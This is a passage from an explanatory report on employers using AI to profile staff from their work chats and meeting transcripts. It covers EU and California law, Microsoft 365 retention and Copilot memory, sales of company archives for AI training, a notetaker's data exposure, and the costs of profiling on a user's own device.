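The Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania had failed to protect Bărbulescu's right to respect for his private life and correspondence. It held that an employer's rules can restrict private life at work but can't reduce it to nothing. Bărbulescu had known about the ban on personal use, but the Romanian courts had not checked whether he knew in advance that the company might read the content of his messages. They also had not asked what justified such close monitoring, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

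The judges listed six factors for national courts to weigh. These factors apply quite naturally to a profile, although the case was about misconduct and involved no AI.

| Factor | How it might apply to a profile of Priya |
|---|---|
| Clear notice before monitoring starts | A policy that allows security checks doesn't tell her that a model will score her personality |
| Extent of the monitoring and the intrusion | The model reads the content of ninety days of conversations, not just the times and recipients |
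| Legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for content | Choosing a team leader is a weaker reason than investigating a suspected data theft |
| Less intrusive alternatives | The employer could hold an interview or ask people who work with her |
| Consequences for the employee | She could lose a promotion because of messages she wrote for another purpose |
| Safeguards | She could see the excerpts and challenge them before anyone decides |

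An employer could do well on some of these factors by giving clear notice, using only project channels and letting staff correct their profiles. *Bărbulescu* therefore doesn't ban profiling, or even secret monitoring in every case, but it makes it hard for an employer to justify storing messages for one purpose and later running a model on all of them for another.

### Voice, text and emotions

The EU's 2024 AI Act adds rules for AI systems on top of the GDPR. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit this ban to inferences from biometric data, so under the guidelines it doesn't cover a model that reads an employee's chats and reports that she is worried.

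Biometric data here means data from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or gait. In the Commission's examples, the ban covers an AI system that infers emotions from the way someone types, but not one that infers them from the content of written text. If Priya writes "I've checked this three times", Article 5 does not prohibit a model from inferring anxiety from her words, but it does prohibit inferring it from the rhythm of her keystrokes.

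This distinction looks rather odd when applied to meetings. One of the Commission's examples of a banned system infers emotions from voices and images in hybrid video calls, even though its purpose is to improve awareness and prevent conflict within the team. But an employer could have the same call transcribed and give only the text to a model, which might reach the same conclusion. That conclusion is more likely to be wrong, because the transcript leaves out tone of voice. The EU lawmakers' concern about unreliable inferences therefore applies at least as strongly to transcript analysis, which the ban does not cover.

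It makes sense to limit the ban, because if it covered all text, it could catch an email program that warns people before they send an angry message. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that it is unclear whether the ban covers a transcription tool that can infer emotions as a secondary function. The Forum is also unsure whether the ban covers tools that infer intentions, such as software that detects from an employee's face in meetings that they plan to resign. The Commission's guidelines generally treat intentions like emotions, but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions.

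The ban would also do little to protect information about Priya's health. Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, and the Commission states that identifying whether someone is sick isn't emotion recognition. She would have to rely on the GDPR's rules on special categories of data.

The Commission's guidelines allow emotion recognition for personal training in a call centre, provided that the results don't go to HR and can't affect the person's assessment, promotion or working relationship. A private coaching tool that tells an employee she sounds impatient could qualify. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding, so a court could still read the ban more broadly or more narrowly.

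### High-risk systems

A text-based profile that falls outside the ban may still be "high-risk", meaning the AI Act allows it under conditions. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which at work include systems intended for recruitment, for decisions on promotion or dismissal, for monitoring and evaluating performance or behaviour, and for allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. Software that assigns a difficult client to an employee because he scored higher on emotional stability is high-risk, but software that assigns clients only by who is available probably isn't.

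Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, as the GDPR defines profiling. An employer therefore cannot exempt a profiling tool by describing it as an aid to a manager's judgement, as employers often do.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are similarly broad. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that human involvement alone doesn't change a system's classification under the draft. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* adds that a system can be high-risk if its output heavily influences how an employer evaluates workers, even when a manager makes the formal decision. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the draft treats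 monitoring more leniently when it supports workers in their performance without pushing for more productivity. An AI writing coach might qualify, unless its scores later appear in a performance review.

Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider and must document the system, manage its risks and test its accuracy. An HR department that pastes staff messages into a chatbot to rank candidates could take on these duties even though it did not build the system.

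The high-risk rules for Annex III, including the employment uses, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The August 2028 date in some timelines is for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then.

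The postponement also gives vendors a reason to release systems sooner. Systems on the market before the new date are exempt from the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a profiling tool in November 2027 and use it for years without these rules applying, but the GDPR would apply throughout.

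### Employer access in the United States

The US has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. The main federal law on workplace messages is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. One part, the Wiretap Act, covers intercepting communications as they happen and is the basis of many of the notetaker lawsuits. Another part, the Stored Communications Act, covers stored messages but exempts access that the provider of the communications service has authorised. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), a federal appeals court applied that exemption to an insurer that had searched an agent's email on its own system.

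Most employers now rent their chat systems from companies like Slack and Microsoft, which makes the exemption less straightforward. In 2008, a federal appeals court held that a pager company had broken the law by giving a California city the text messages of a police officer, Jeff Quon. The city paid for the service, but neither Quon nor the people he wrote to had consented. The Supreme Court later ruled for the city on a separate constitutional question, finding its search reasonable.

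Employers deal with legal limits on monitoring by getting employees' consent. A typical policy says that the company may monitor and read anything on its systems, and employees accept it when they start work. European regulators would consider that consent doubtful, but US courts generally accept it. The employer still can't use a saved password to read an employee's private Gmail account, because the policy doesn't make that account part of the company's systems.

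Once the employer has lawful access, the federal communications law does not limit what the employer infers, but other federal laws sometimes do. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a company gave employees seeking promotion a test that included the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that psychologists also use to diagnose mental illness. The company said it only wanted to measure personality traits, but a federal appeals court held that the test was still a medical examination, which the Americans with Disabilities Act restricts. An employer whose AI profile reports signs of depression could face the same argument, although reading old messages is less obviously an "examination" than asking someone to answer 500 questions.

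### Inferences and automated decisions in California

California's privacy act comes closest to regulating the profile itself. Its definition of personal information includes inferences a business draws to profile someone's characteristics, "psychological trends", behaviour, attitudes, intelligence or abilities. The state's attorney general confirmed in 2022 that this covers inferences a business generates internally, even from public information. The act has fully covered employees since January 2023, but it applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds. Priya would lose its protection if she moved to a small firm or a public university.

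Unlike the GDPR, the act doesn't require a legal basis for each use. It gives people notice and a set of rights, and it limits businesses to uses that are reasonably necessary and proportionate. One of these rights, according to a California Assembly committee summary, is to limit how a business uses sensitive information. This includes the contents of people's mail, email and texts unless the business is the intended recipient. Priya could argue that she wrote to Tom, not the company, while the company would answer that she wrote on its behalf.

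The state's privacy agency added regulations that took effect in January 2026. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses automated technology to make significant decisions, including promotions, must give notice beforehand and explain the logic on request. It must also let people opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. These duties apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, so they don't cover decisions where a manager understands the output, considers other information and has the authority to decide differently.

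The agency also requires a business to carry out a risk assessment before it uses automated processing to infer an employee's ability, performance, reliability, health or behaviour from systematic observation at work. This duty applies even if a human makes every decision. An employer that regularly analyses meeting recordings is probably covered, but a single analysis of old chats might not count as systematic observation. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess the profiling they were already doing when the regulations took effect.

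On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed four more laws on AI at work. Two are relevant to profiling; the others cover layoff notices and surveillance in bathrooms, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The signed text of Senate Bill 947, available in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, starting July 1, 2027. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the system's result or other relevant information, such as work product or peer reviews, and must give the employee written notice. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

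These provisions do not include promotion. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California Senate, listed promotion among employment decisions and defined "predictive behavior analysis" to include inferring a worker's personality. Legislators later removed both the reference to promotion and the definition. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they also removed workers' proposed rights to a copy of twelve months of their data and to sue for damages.

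The clause in the signed law that may matter most to Priya bars employers from using an automated decision system to infer an employee's protected status. In California, this includes disability, medical condition, religion and sexual orientation. The clause applies whatever the employer does with the inference, and has no exception for employees who agree. It should cover a system that scores Priya as likely to have a medical condition. It is less certain to cover one that mentions her health once in a long written summary, because the law defines automated decision systems as ones that issue "simplified output", such as a score or classification.

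Under Assembly Bill 1883, employers may not use AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883*. The definition of such tools includes systems that collect communications, and the ban doesn't mention biometric data. It could therefore cover a model that reads chats, which the EU ban doesn't. HR Dive notes that employers may still use surveillance tools to ensure safety. It is unclear whether a lasting trait counts as an emotional state. "Priya is anxious about the client figures" clearly describes an emotional state, but an employer could argue that "Priya is an anxious person" does not.

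### One promotion under both systems

Suppose that in early 2028 Priya and Tom both apply to lead their team. Their employer uses newly released software to analyse ninety days of their chats and meeting transcripts, and gives a panel of three managers a style profile of each candidate. Priya scores high for preciseness and worrying, while Tom scores high for expressiveness. The panel interviews both and chooses Tom, noting that he seems calmer under pressure.

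If the candidates work in Dublin, the employer has legal problems even before the panel meets. The software's analysis of both candidates counts as profiling under the GDPR, and their consent carries little legal weight. The employer would have to show that it needed the scores, even though they are weak and it was already holding interviews. The archive probably also contains health data, and the employer has no obvious exception that would let it process that data. If it never warned staff about this use of their data, *Bărbulescu* also counts against it.

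The GDPR also restricts decisions with significant effects that rest solely on automated processing (Article 22), so the panel's role matters here too. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. The employer would probably fall outside Article 22 if the three managers interviewed both candidates and argued about them, but might not if they simply picked the higher score.

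The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work doesn't apply because the software read only text, though it would if the notetaker had inferred "calmer" from Tom's voice. The software is high-risk because it is meant to inform promotions, so the employer must tell employees and their representatives about it before using it and assign a competent person to oversee it. Priya can ask the employer to explain what part the system played in the decision.

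In San Francisco, the employer can probably read the messages under its monitoring policy, and it doesn't have to prove that the profile was necessary in the European legal sense. The profiles are personal information, so the employer had to tell staff that it collects and uses them. It should also have done a risk assessment if it observed staff systematically. The rules on automated decisions probably don't apply, because the panel interviewed the candidates and could disagree with the software. The corroboration and notice rules in SB 947 probably don't apply either, because missing out on a promotion is neither discipline nor dismissal.

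Priya's best argument in California would be about the worrying score. If the software inferred how she felt in particular meetings, the employer may have broken AB 1883. If the software inferred a medical condition from her Thursday mornings, the employer may have broken SB 947, and she could also claim disability discrimination. If the software made neither inference, the employer may well have acted lawfully, however inaccurate the profile was.

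If Priya had made the profile herself and brought it to the interview to show how precise she is, her choice to share it would help the employer. But once the panel filed it and compared it with Tom's, the employer would be using personal data to make a decision about her. In Dublin, it would still need its own legal basis for that and couldn't rely on Priya's household exemption.

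## What the organisation keeps and who can use it

The software that compared Priya with Tom needed ninety days of their messages, which their employer still had. That is normal, because Teams keeps chats indefinitely unless an administrator sets a rule for deleting them. Priya can delete her own messages from the conversation she sees, but her employer's rules determine whether any other copies are deleted.

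### Where the records are

Microsoft 365 is a good example because many employers use it and Microsoft documents its retention in detail. An administrator can set a retention policy to keep records for a fixed time, delete them after a fixed time, or do both.

| Record | Where Microsoft 365 stores it | What happens if a user deletes it while a policy requires keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and group chats | A hidden folder in each participant's mailbox | It moves to a second hidden folder until the period ends |
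| Channel posts | A hidden folder in the team's shared mailbox | The same |
| Meeting recordings and transcripts | Usually the organiser's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage | A copy stays in a separate preservation library |
| Copilot prompts and responses | A hidden folder in the mailbox of the person who used Copilot | It moves to a second hidden folder until the period ends |

Suppose Priya's employer keeps chats for three years and then deletes them. The day after her conversation with Tom, Priya thinks she sounded nervous and deletes the message about rechecking the figures. The message disappears from Teams for both of them, but a copy stays in the hidden folder for the rest of the three years. If she had edited the message instead, Microsoft 365 would have kept the original wording. She can't delete Tom's messages at all, including the one that hinted at a health problem.

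When the three-year retention period ends, a background job deletes the message. The job can take a week to start and has to run twice, so the message may remain for another two weeks.

Large organisations often have several retention policies, which can conflict. In Microsoft's system, keeping an item takes priority over deleting it, and the longest retention period applies. If the whole company deletes chats after one year but the finance department must keep them for seven, finance staff's chats are kept for seven years. Each mailbox follows the policies that apply to its owner, so if Tom works in finance and Priya doesn't, his copy of their chat can outlast hers by six years.

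Leaving the company doesn't remove Priya's messages either. If the employer deletes her account while a policy still covers her chats, Microsoft 365 makes her mailbox "inactive". Nobody can log into it, but investigators can still search it.

### Holds and searches

A legal hold suspends these time limits until someone lifts it. Suppose a client threatens to sue over the figures two years after the conversation, and the employer's lawyers put a hold on Priya's and Tom's mailboxes. If the lawsuit takes four years, the thread is kept for six, despite the three-year limit. Priya can still delete messages as usual and may not notice the hold, because the software doesn't alert her, although employers often send staff a written notice.

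To search the records, an investigator with the right permissions opens an eDiscovery case and chooses whose mailboxes and files to include. The investigator can narrow the search by date, participant or keyword. The search covers the hidden folders, so it finds messages that users believe they have deleted. It can also collect the rest of the conversation from the 12 hours before and after a matching chat message. A search for "client figures" could therefore return Priya's whole thread, including the mention of her Thursday mornings and her request for a list of projects, though neither concerns the client.

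An ordinary manager can't run such a search. The employer decides who can, and in a big company it is usually a few people in legal, compliance or security. This protects employees from a nosy boss, but the employer can change who has access.

### What Copilot remembers

Retention policies keep what people wrote, but Copilot also creates new records that describe the people who use it. Microsoft calls the software that does this Work IQ. In *A closer look at Work IQ*, Patton (2026), who works at Microsoft, describes it as the layer that personalises Copilot to a user and their organisation. Patton says it helps Copilot learn what skills people have, whom they work with and for, how often they collaborate and how quickly they communicate.

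Copilot has two kinds of memory. Explicit memory contains what the user has told Copilot, either as standing instructions or as single facts to remember. If Priya asks Copilot to remember that she likes short answers, it saves that as a note. Copilot builds implicit memory by drawing conclusions from the user's chat history, without the user having to ask. Patton calls this inferred profile "a durable body of insights".

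Writing for Microsoft in *Unlock the power of personalization*, Bothra (2025) at first described Copilot as saving information only when the user clearly intended it to, a limit that implicit memory removes. Under that limit, Copilot would remember "I prefer Python for all data science tasks" but would not conclude anything from a request to write some Python code.

The chat history is what the user has typed to Copilot, so it doesn't automatically include conversations with colleagues. Patton announced in March 2026 that Microsoft would start adding "activity patterns" from Teams, Outlook, Word, Excel and PowerPoint within months. The phrase could mean counts and timestamps, or what people write. If it includes the text of Teams chats, Tom's messages could affect what Copilot remembers about Priya.

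Microsoft has released these features at different times, and later than planned:

- Saved memories and custom instructions have been available to business users since 2025.
- Memory inferred from chat history went into public preview in November 2025. In a notice to administrators, Microsoft (2025) first planned the general release for January 2026, and later moved it to between mid-September and late October.
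- Memory based on Teams, Outlook and other work activity was still in development in May 2026, when Microsoft (2026) gave July as the release date on its public roadmap.

The July date is weak evidence that the third feature has reached users, given that the second was about eight months late.

Copilot's memory is on by default. Users can view, edit and delete what it has saved, switch memory off, or use a temporary chat for something sensitive. Administrators can disable memory for everyone or for particular people, and it should stay off after the chat-history update for anyone who had already switched it off. These are decent controls for people who know about them. In the only comment under Bothra's announcement, a reader asks why Copilot collects other things in their work profile, and how to change or delete them.

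The employer can also search these memories through Purview eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for the searches described above, according to Bothra. That post described memory as facts that users chose to share, so the statement may not cover everything Copilot now infers. An investigator could often manage without the inferences, because the prompts and responses behind them are also searchable. If Priya deletes a memory, a retention policy can still preserve the chat it came from.

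### Why employers keep messages

The law requires some employers to keep work messages. US securities rules, for example, require brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years. In 2022, 16 Wall Street firms agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission more than $1.1 billion because they had not kept business texts from their employees' personal phones.

Other employers have to preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit, which can help employees as much as employers. Laura Zubulake, a trader in New York, sued the bank UBS for sex discrimination in 2002. Some UBS staff had deleted relevant emails even after lawyers told them to keep everything, and only some of the deleted emails survived on backup tapes. The judge told the jury it could assume that the missing emails would have hurt the bank's case, and in 2005 the jury awarded her about $29 million.

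Priya might one day need her employer's archive herself, to prove something she would have trouble proving from memory. If the client blames her for a mistake in the figures, the thread shows that she had checked them three times and wanted to check again. If a colleague harasses her in chat and then deletes the messages, her employer still has them under its retention policy.

Security teams use old messages to find out what an intruder read or which link an employee clicked. When somebody leaves, old messages also help their successor work out, for example, why the team promised a client a discount.

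These reasons don't justify keeping everything forever. A security team may need some records for months and a broker may need some for years, but hardly anyone needs casual chats from ten years ago. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary for its purpose, so an employer covered by it should have a reason for the period it chooses. A short period isn't always better for staff, though, because quick deletion can destroy evidence against the employer. In 2023, in a lawsuit brought by the games company Epic, a federal judge in California found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, many of which were deleted after 24 hours by default.

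The better objection is that once the archive exists, someone may find another use for it. A lawsuit about client figures involves a few people and a specific question, which can be answered without giving anyone a personality score.

### Archives for sale

One such use is training AI models. AI companies want office records because they are building agents that do office work, and these agents need simulated workplaces to practise in. Developers call these workplaces reinforcement learning gyms and fill them with realistic emails, documents and calendars. According to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, one practice task is planning a colleague's birthday celebration.

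Companies that are closing down have become suppliers of AI training data. QOSHE's *AI's New Training Data* (2026) excerpts an April 2026 Forbes story about one case. Shanna Johnson was winding down cielo24, a transcription and captioning company, with the help of SimpleClosure, a startup that handles the paperwork of closing a business. After payroll, taxes and investor consents, the last step was to sell the digital material left from 13 years of work.

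SimpleClosure told Forbes that it had processed nearly 100 such deals in a year, for $10,000 to $100,000 each. Landymore reports in *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* that founders recovered over $1 million in total. If the total was not much over $1 million, the average was slightly above $10,000, so most companies must have received amounts near the bottom of the range. That is a small sum for years of other people's conversations, but it may still help a founder with debts.

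SimpleClosure states that it removes personally identifiable information first. Parts of its sales platform were still in beta because of that work, according to the Forbes text reproduced in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. Bobby Samuels has a commercial interest in the trade because he runs Protege, a company that vets data and sells it to AI developers. He still warned that if anonymisation goes wrong, buyers could see what individual people did, and some of it could appear in a model's output. Marc Rotenberg, the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected to treating the records as generic data because they are about "identifiable people".

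In the largest known sale, Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal data in August 2026 with a bid of $10 million. The airline had stopped flying in May. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) reports that Google planned to use the data to improve its products and AI models. The archive included an estimated 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages, so the bid came to less than two cents a message, even if the rest of the data is counted as worthless.

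Nobody had asked the staff about the plan to auction personal data. CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction* reports that members and staff of the flight attendants' union discovered it in the bankruptcy filings. The union objected in court, arguing that the privacy protections did not adequately cover sensitive information (Hong, 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*).

The original terms gave it good reason to worry. The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* explains that the sale agreement let Google choose and pay the firm that would remove the identities. The agreement also required the firm to preserve "referential integrity", meaning that links between records survive. If Priya had worked at Spirit and become Employee 4471 in one message, she would have had to be Employee 4471 in all the others.

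Those links make the data useful for training, because an agent can't learn how a team resolves a problem if it can't tell which messages came from the same person. They also preserve most of what a model needs to build a profile. The model could infer that Employee 4471 is careful, works late and is never free on Thursday mornings. Anyone who later learned that Employee 4471 is Priya would then have a profile of her.

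The dispute led to better privacy terms for the sale. *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that an independent agent chosen in consultation with the unions would review the de-identified data. Google may not try to re-identify anyone, and must keep the data confidential and process it in a secure environment. The union withdrew its objection on November 9, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on November 17. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) says the sale excludes health and medical data, alcohol and drug test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identification documents.

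These exclusions work best for records that someone has already labelled. A folder of drug tests is easy to leave out, but finding every chat from which a reader could infer an illness is much harder, as Priya's thread shows.

The size of the archive makes this worse. Suppose one in ten of the 600 million emails and chats contains a detail that would identify a person. Even if the cleaning removed 99.9% of those details, 60,000 messages would still contain one. The real figures could be better or worse, but the cleaning will almost certainly miss some details in an archive this large.

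The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, filed a brief supporting the flight attendants. EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails* includes a passage from WIRED's November report in which EPIC's general counsel, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, doubts that anonymising can fully solve the privacy problem. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy startup Cloaked, told Smalley that whenever someone copies, licenses or breaches such a dataset, somebody finds a way to connect the data points. The poor record of anonymised chat logs supports both views.

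Still, Google bought the archive to train agents and has no obvious interest in whether a particular flight attendant was anxious in 2023, so the risk to any one former employee from this sale is probably small. The sale matters more as a precedent. Spirit's staff wrote those messages to keep an airline running, and they got better terms only because their union read the court papers. A startup with 12 employees is unlikely to have a union.

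Lawmakers in Washington state want to ban such sales. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a proposed Worker Data Privacy Act that would also cover de-identified records. Its sponsor, Mary Fosse, complained that current state law lets employers treat workers' messages "like scrap metal".

### The open database at tl;dv

An archive can also reach outsiders by accident. The risk grows with the number of copies, and AI notetakers add copies on their own servers. Thomas and Pregasen (2026), in *AI Meeting Assistants*, point out that these tools record calls and also build searchable archives of past conversations.

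In 2026, the notetaker tl;dv, which has over two million users, left part of its database open to anyone with an account, even a free one. Bobdahacker (2026), the security researcher who found the problem, explains in *tl;dv (Too Lazy; Didn't Validate)* that any of these users could look up every customer's meetings. The database held 181,874 meeting records from 84,312 users, including government staff in 23 countries. Each record gave its creator's email address, the times, and an ID that worked as a link to the call.

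About 1,000 of those calls were in progress at any moment. To prove the point, bobdahacker joined two of them. One was a Malaysian education ministry presentation with more than 157 participants. In the other, US students building an app were discussing how to check email addresses.

Private recordings and transcripts were not exposed. The researcher found that tl;dv had locked the parts of the database that held them. In a check of 27,334 meeting IDs, just over 1,000 meetings were open to anyone with the link because someone had set them to public.

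In its reply, tl;dv said that the exposed data was "strictly limited to metadata" and that an outsider could enter a live call only if the organiser let them in. This fairly corrects the idea that anyone could read the transcripts, but the times and email addresses could still show who was holding meetings late at night or which manager had started meeting a competitor.

The researcher and tl;dv disagree about how long the problem lasted. The researcher reported it on January 28, wrote to tl;dv in February and March that it still worked, and wrote again on July 22. tl;dv says there were two flaws, and that it fixed the first months earlier and closed the second within 24 hours of discovering it. An outside testing firm has confirmed this account in a signed statement, which tl;dv offers to customers and prospective customers. Paubox, an email security company, notes that the news site Dark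 Reading described the problem as still live on August 4. If so, tl;dv didn't close it within 24 hours of the July message. tl;dv's chief technology officer, Allan Bettarel, accepted responsibility for failing to keep the researcher informed.

The people on the calls controlled none of this. A participant who never signed up for tl;dv could have deleted all their own messages and files, and the record of the meeting would still have been on tl;dv's servers.

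### Profiles made years later

A model infers a profile from a person's messages. If Priya deletes her profile, the messages and the model remain, so her employer can make another whenever it likes, even without knowing that the first existed. It can also profile Tom, who finds the idea creepy and has never made a profile of himself.

A pipeline like ASPECT would need 322 requests to a model to profile one employee whose archive fills ten batches, or 161,000 requests for 500 such employees. Software can send these unattended, so the work involved is modest. Most employers probably have no plans to do this, and in Europe they would struggle to find a lawful basis for it. But the cost is no longer much of an obstacle, and an employer that keeps its messages could analyse them later with better models.

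A better model would make fewer of the mistakes that ASPECT made with sarcasm and job roles. An employer who reads the archive later also knows what happened next, which makes the same messages easier to interpret. If Priya takes six weeks of sick leave in April, her earlier message about Thursday mornings looks like the start of an illness.

Hindsight can mislead as well. Suppose Priya resigns the following year, and her employer asks a model when she began to lose interest in her job. The model will probably find signs, such as a short reply in May, a meeting she skipped in June, or the request for a list of her projects. It could find similar signs for people who stayed. ASPECT also failed to look for counter-evidence, but this would do more harm in a dispute, where the person asking already has a theory.

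The people in charge of the archive may also change. Priya may be right to trust her employer's promise never to profile its staff, but a merger could give the archive to managers who never made that promise, or it could be auctioned in a bankruptcy. By then she may have left, with no easy way to find out what the new owner is doing with her messages.

The archives are likely to hold more information over time. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) reports that staff are under increasing pressure to communicate in ways that allow AI to harvest the information. A team that moves its corridor conversations into a channel so that an assistant can learn from them also adds to the data available for any later profile. This might make the profile more accurate, since ASPECT missed much of people's small talk.

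How much Priya loses by profiling herself depends partly on where she does it, even though her employer already has her messages. Suppose she asks Copilot at work what her chats reveal about her, and it answers that she seems anxious about making mistakes. Under a retention policy, Microsoft 365 keeps the question and the answer in her mailbox, even if she deletes the conversation. An investigator who searched her Copilot history for "anxious" would find that answer, even though neither she nor Tom used the word in their thread.

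## What processing on the user's own device protects

If Priya had put the same question to a model running on her own laptop, Microsoft 365 would have had no question or answer to keep. Developers call many tools "local", which suggests similar protection, but they use the word for three different arrangements, and each exposes her messages to different people.

### Three meanings of "local"

On-device processing, in the loosest sense, keeps only the files and the program's window on the laptop. The program prepares Priya's export and saves the results there, but sends the text to a hosted model for analysis. The company that runs the model receives her messages and Tom's, even if it promises not to keep them.

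"Local" can also mean that an organisation runs the model on its own servers. This benefits the organisation because its messages stay inside systems it controls. It benefits Priya less because her employer can log what she sends to the model and what comes back.

In the strict sense of on-device processing, the model runs on the user's own machine. The user downloads it once and needs no connection afterwards, so they can check this by switching off the Wi-Fi and trying to make a profile. If the program still works, the model is on the machine. The test can't rule out that the program will send something when the connection returns.

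### What left the laptops in the ASPECT study

ASPECT would have failed this test. Shang and colleagues write that participants exported their messages and "processed them locally on their own devices", and that all collection and processing took place there. But they also write that OpenAI's o1 performed all the inference, and OpenAI offered o1 only as a hosted model, so the text must have been sent to a server. The laptops ran the rest of the software, including the web pages where participants answered the questionnaire and reviewed their profiles.

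ASPECT scans the export once per facet, so each message, including those from colleagues, must have gone to the model 23 times.

The researchers say the data stayed within "enterprise boundaries", which suggests a server that the organisation ran or had under contract. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, so this would have been easy to set up. But the researchers don't state in the main text who ran the server, whether it logged the requests, how long any logs lasted or who could read them. A server that kept logs for a month would have held 20 employees' conversations, along with excerpts sorted by personality facet, while one without logs would have exposed very little.

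Such a server would keep the text from outsiders but not necessarily from the employer, so an employee could reasonably agree to processing on their own device but refuse it on the server.

### Profiling without an AI company

Some newer systems avoid sending text to an AI company. *A Pedagogically Demonstrative Model Visualizing the Pathway from Online Interactions* (Khan, Pennington and Knijnenburg, 2026) describes a teaching tool that shows people how their online activity turns into advertising. The tool uses gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. A user supplies at least four archives, such as their search, YouTube, location and shopping histories. The model infers three to nine interests from each archive alone and from every combination of the four, giving 15 sets of interests. It also rates how much each interest would reveal about the person's private life.

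The researchers call the model "locally hosted", but it runs on a secure university server. Users first upload their archives to a university folder on Box, a cloud storage service. An employer that offered its staff the same design would hold both the archives and the profiles.

The study doesn't show whether the profiles were right, because the six people aged 15 to 19 who tried the tool all looked at a diagram based on the first author's data. The tool could probably move to a good laptop, since OpenAI designed gpt-oss-20b to run in 16 GB of memory.

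In *LogToPersona*, Alajrami, Bohdal and colleagues (2026) at Samsung aim for processing that is "local" in the strict sense. They want a phone to infer its owner's job, routines, spending, health habits and worries from a one-day log of events such as opening an app, searching for something or making a payment. Speed matters little because the phone can do the work while nobody is using it, but memory matters a lot because the phone's operating system shuts down programs that need too much.

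A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it reads, it stores numbers that it will need later, in what engineers call the key-value cache. In a standard model, the size of the cache is:

cache = tokens × layers × heads × numbers per head × 2 × bytes per number

Layers and heads are parts of the model, and the 2 is there because each head stores two lists, the keys and the values. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and 8 such heads, with 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number. That comes to about 0.14 MB per token. A day's log averages 29,700 tokens, so its cache takes 4.1 GB. The compressed model takes another 2.2 GB, for a total of 6.3 GB. Alajrami and colleagues consider 4 GB a generous limit for one program on a phone.

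They solve this by shortening the log. A second small model converts each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The filter then goes through the day in order and drops any entry that is almost the same as one it has already kept. This cuts the average log to 11,600 tokens and Qwen3-4B's total to 3.8 GB. Its accuracy score fell only slightly, from 69.8 to 69.7 out of 100. With filtered logs, the nine models the researchers tested scored between 69.3 and 77.5.

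A different model might have worked just as well. Google's Gemma-4-E2B has a much smaller cache, needed only about 1 GB for the full log, and scored 75.1.

The accuracy scores are hard to interpret. The researchers had a model generate 1,600 fictional people and a matching day's log for each, so the clues may be clearer than in real life. For free-text answers such as occupation, another model, E5, scored how similar the prediction was to the correct answer. E5's developers note that its similarity scores tend to fall between 0.7 and 1, so a wrong answer could still score highly. The researchers give no baseline score for guessing without the log. They calculated the memory figures and measured speed on server hardware, so nobody has yet shown how well the method runs on a phone.

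### Twenty hours for one profile

Priya's archive is much longer than a day of phone activity. Suppose she spends 10 hours a week in recorded meetings for 13 weeks, and people in them speak 150 words a minute:

10 × 13 × 60 × 150 = 1,170,000 words

English text has roughly four tokens for every three words, so this is about 1.6 million tokens. Reading them all at once with Qwen3-4B would require a cache of about 220 GB, so the program has to work in batches. At 30,000 tokens each, there would be 53 batches. Scanning every batch once for each of 23 facets means reading about 36 million tokens, which takes about 20 hours at 500 tokens a second.

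Reading speed is the least certain of these assumptions. A slow laptop might read 100 tokens a second and take 100 hours. The server hardware in Samsung's tests read nearly 2,500 a second with Qwen3-4B, which would cut the time to four hours. The estimate also leaves out Priya's chats and the time the model spends writing. If each of the roughly 1,200 scans produced 500 tokens of excerpts and notes, at 20 tokens a second, writing would add about eight hours.

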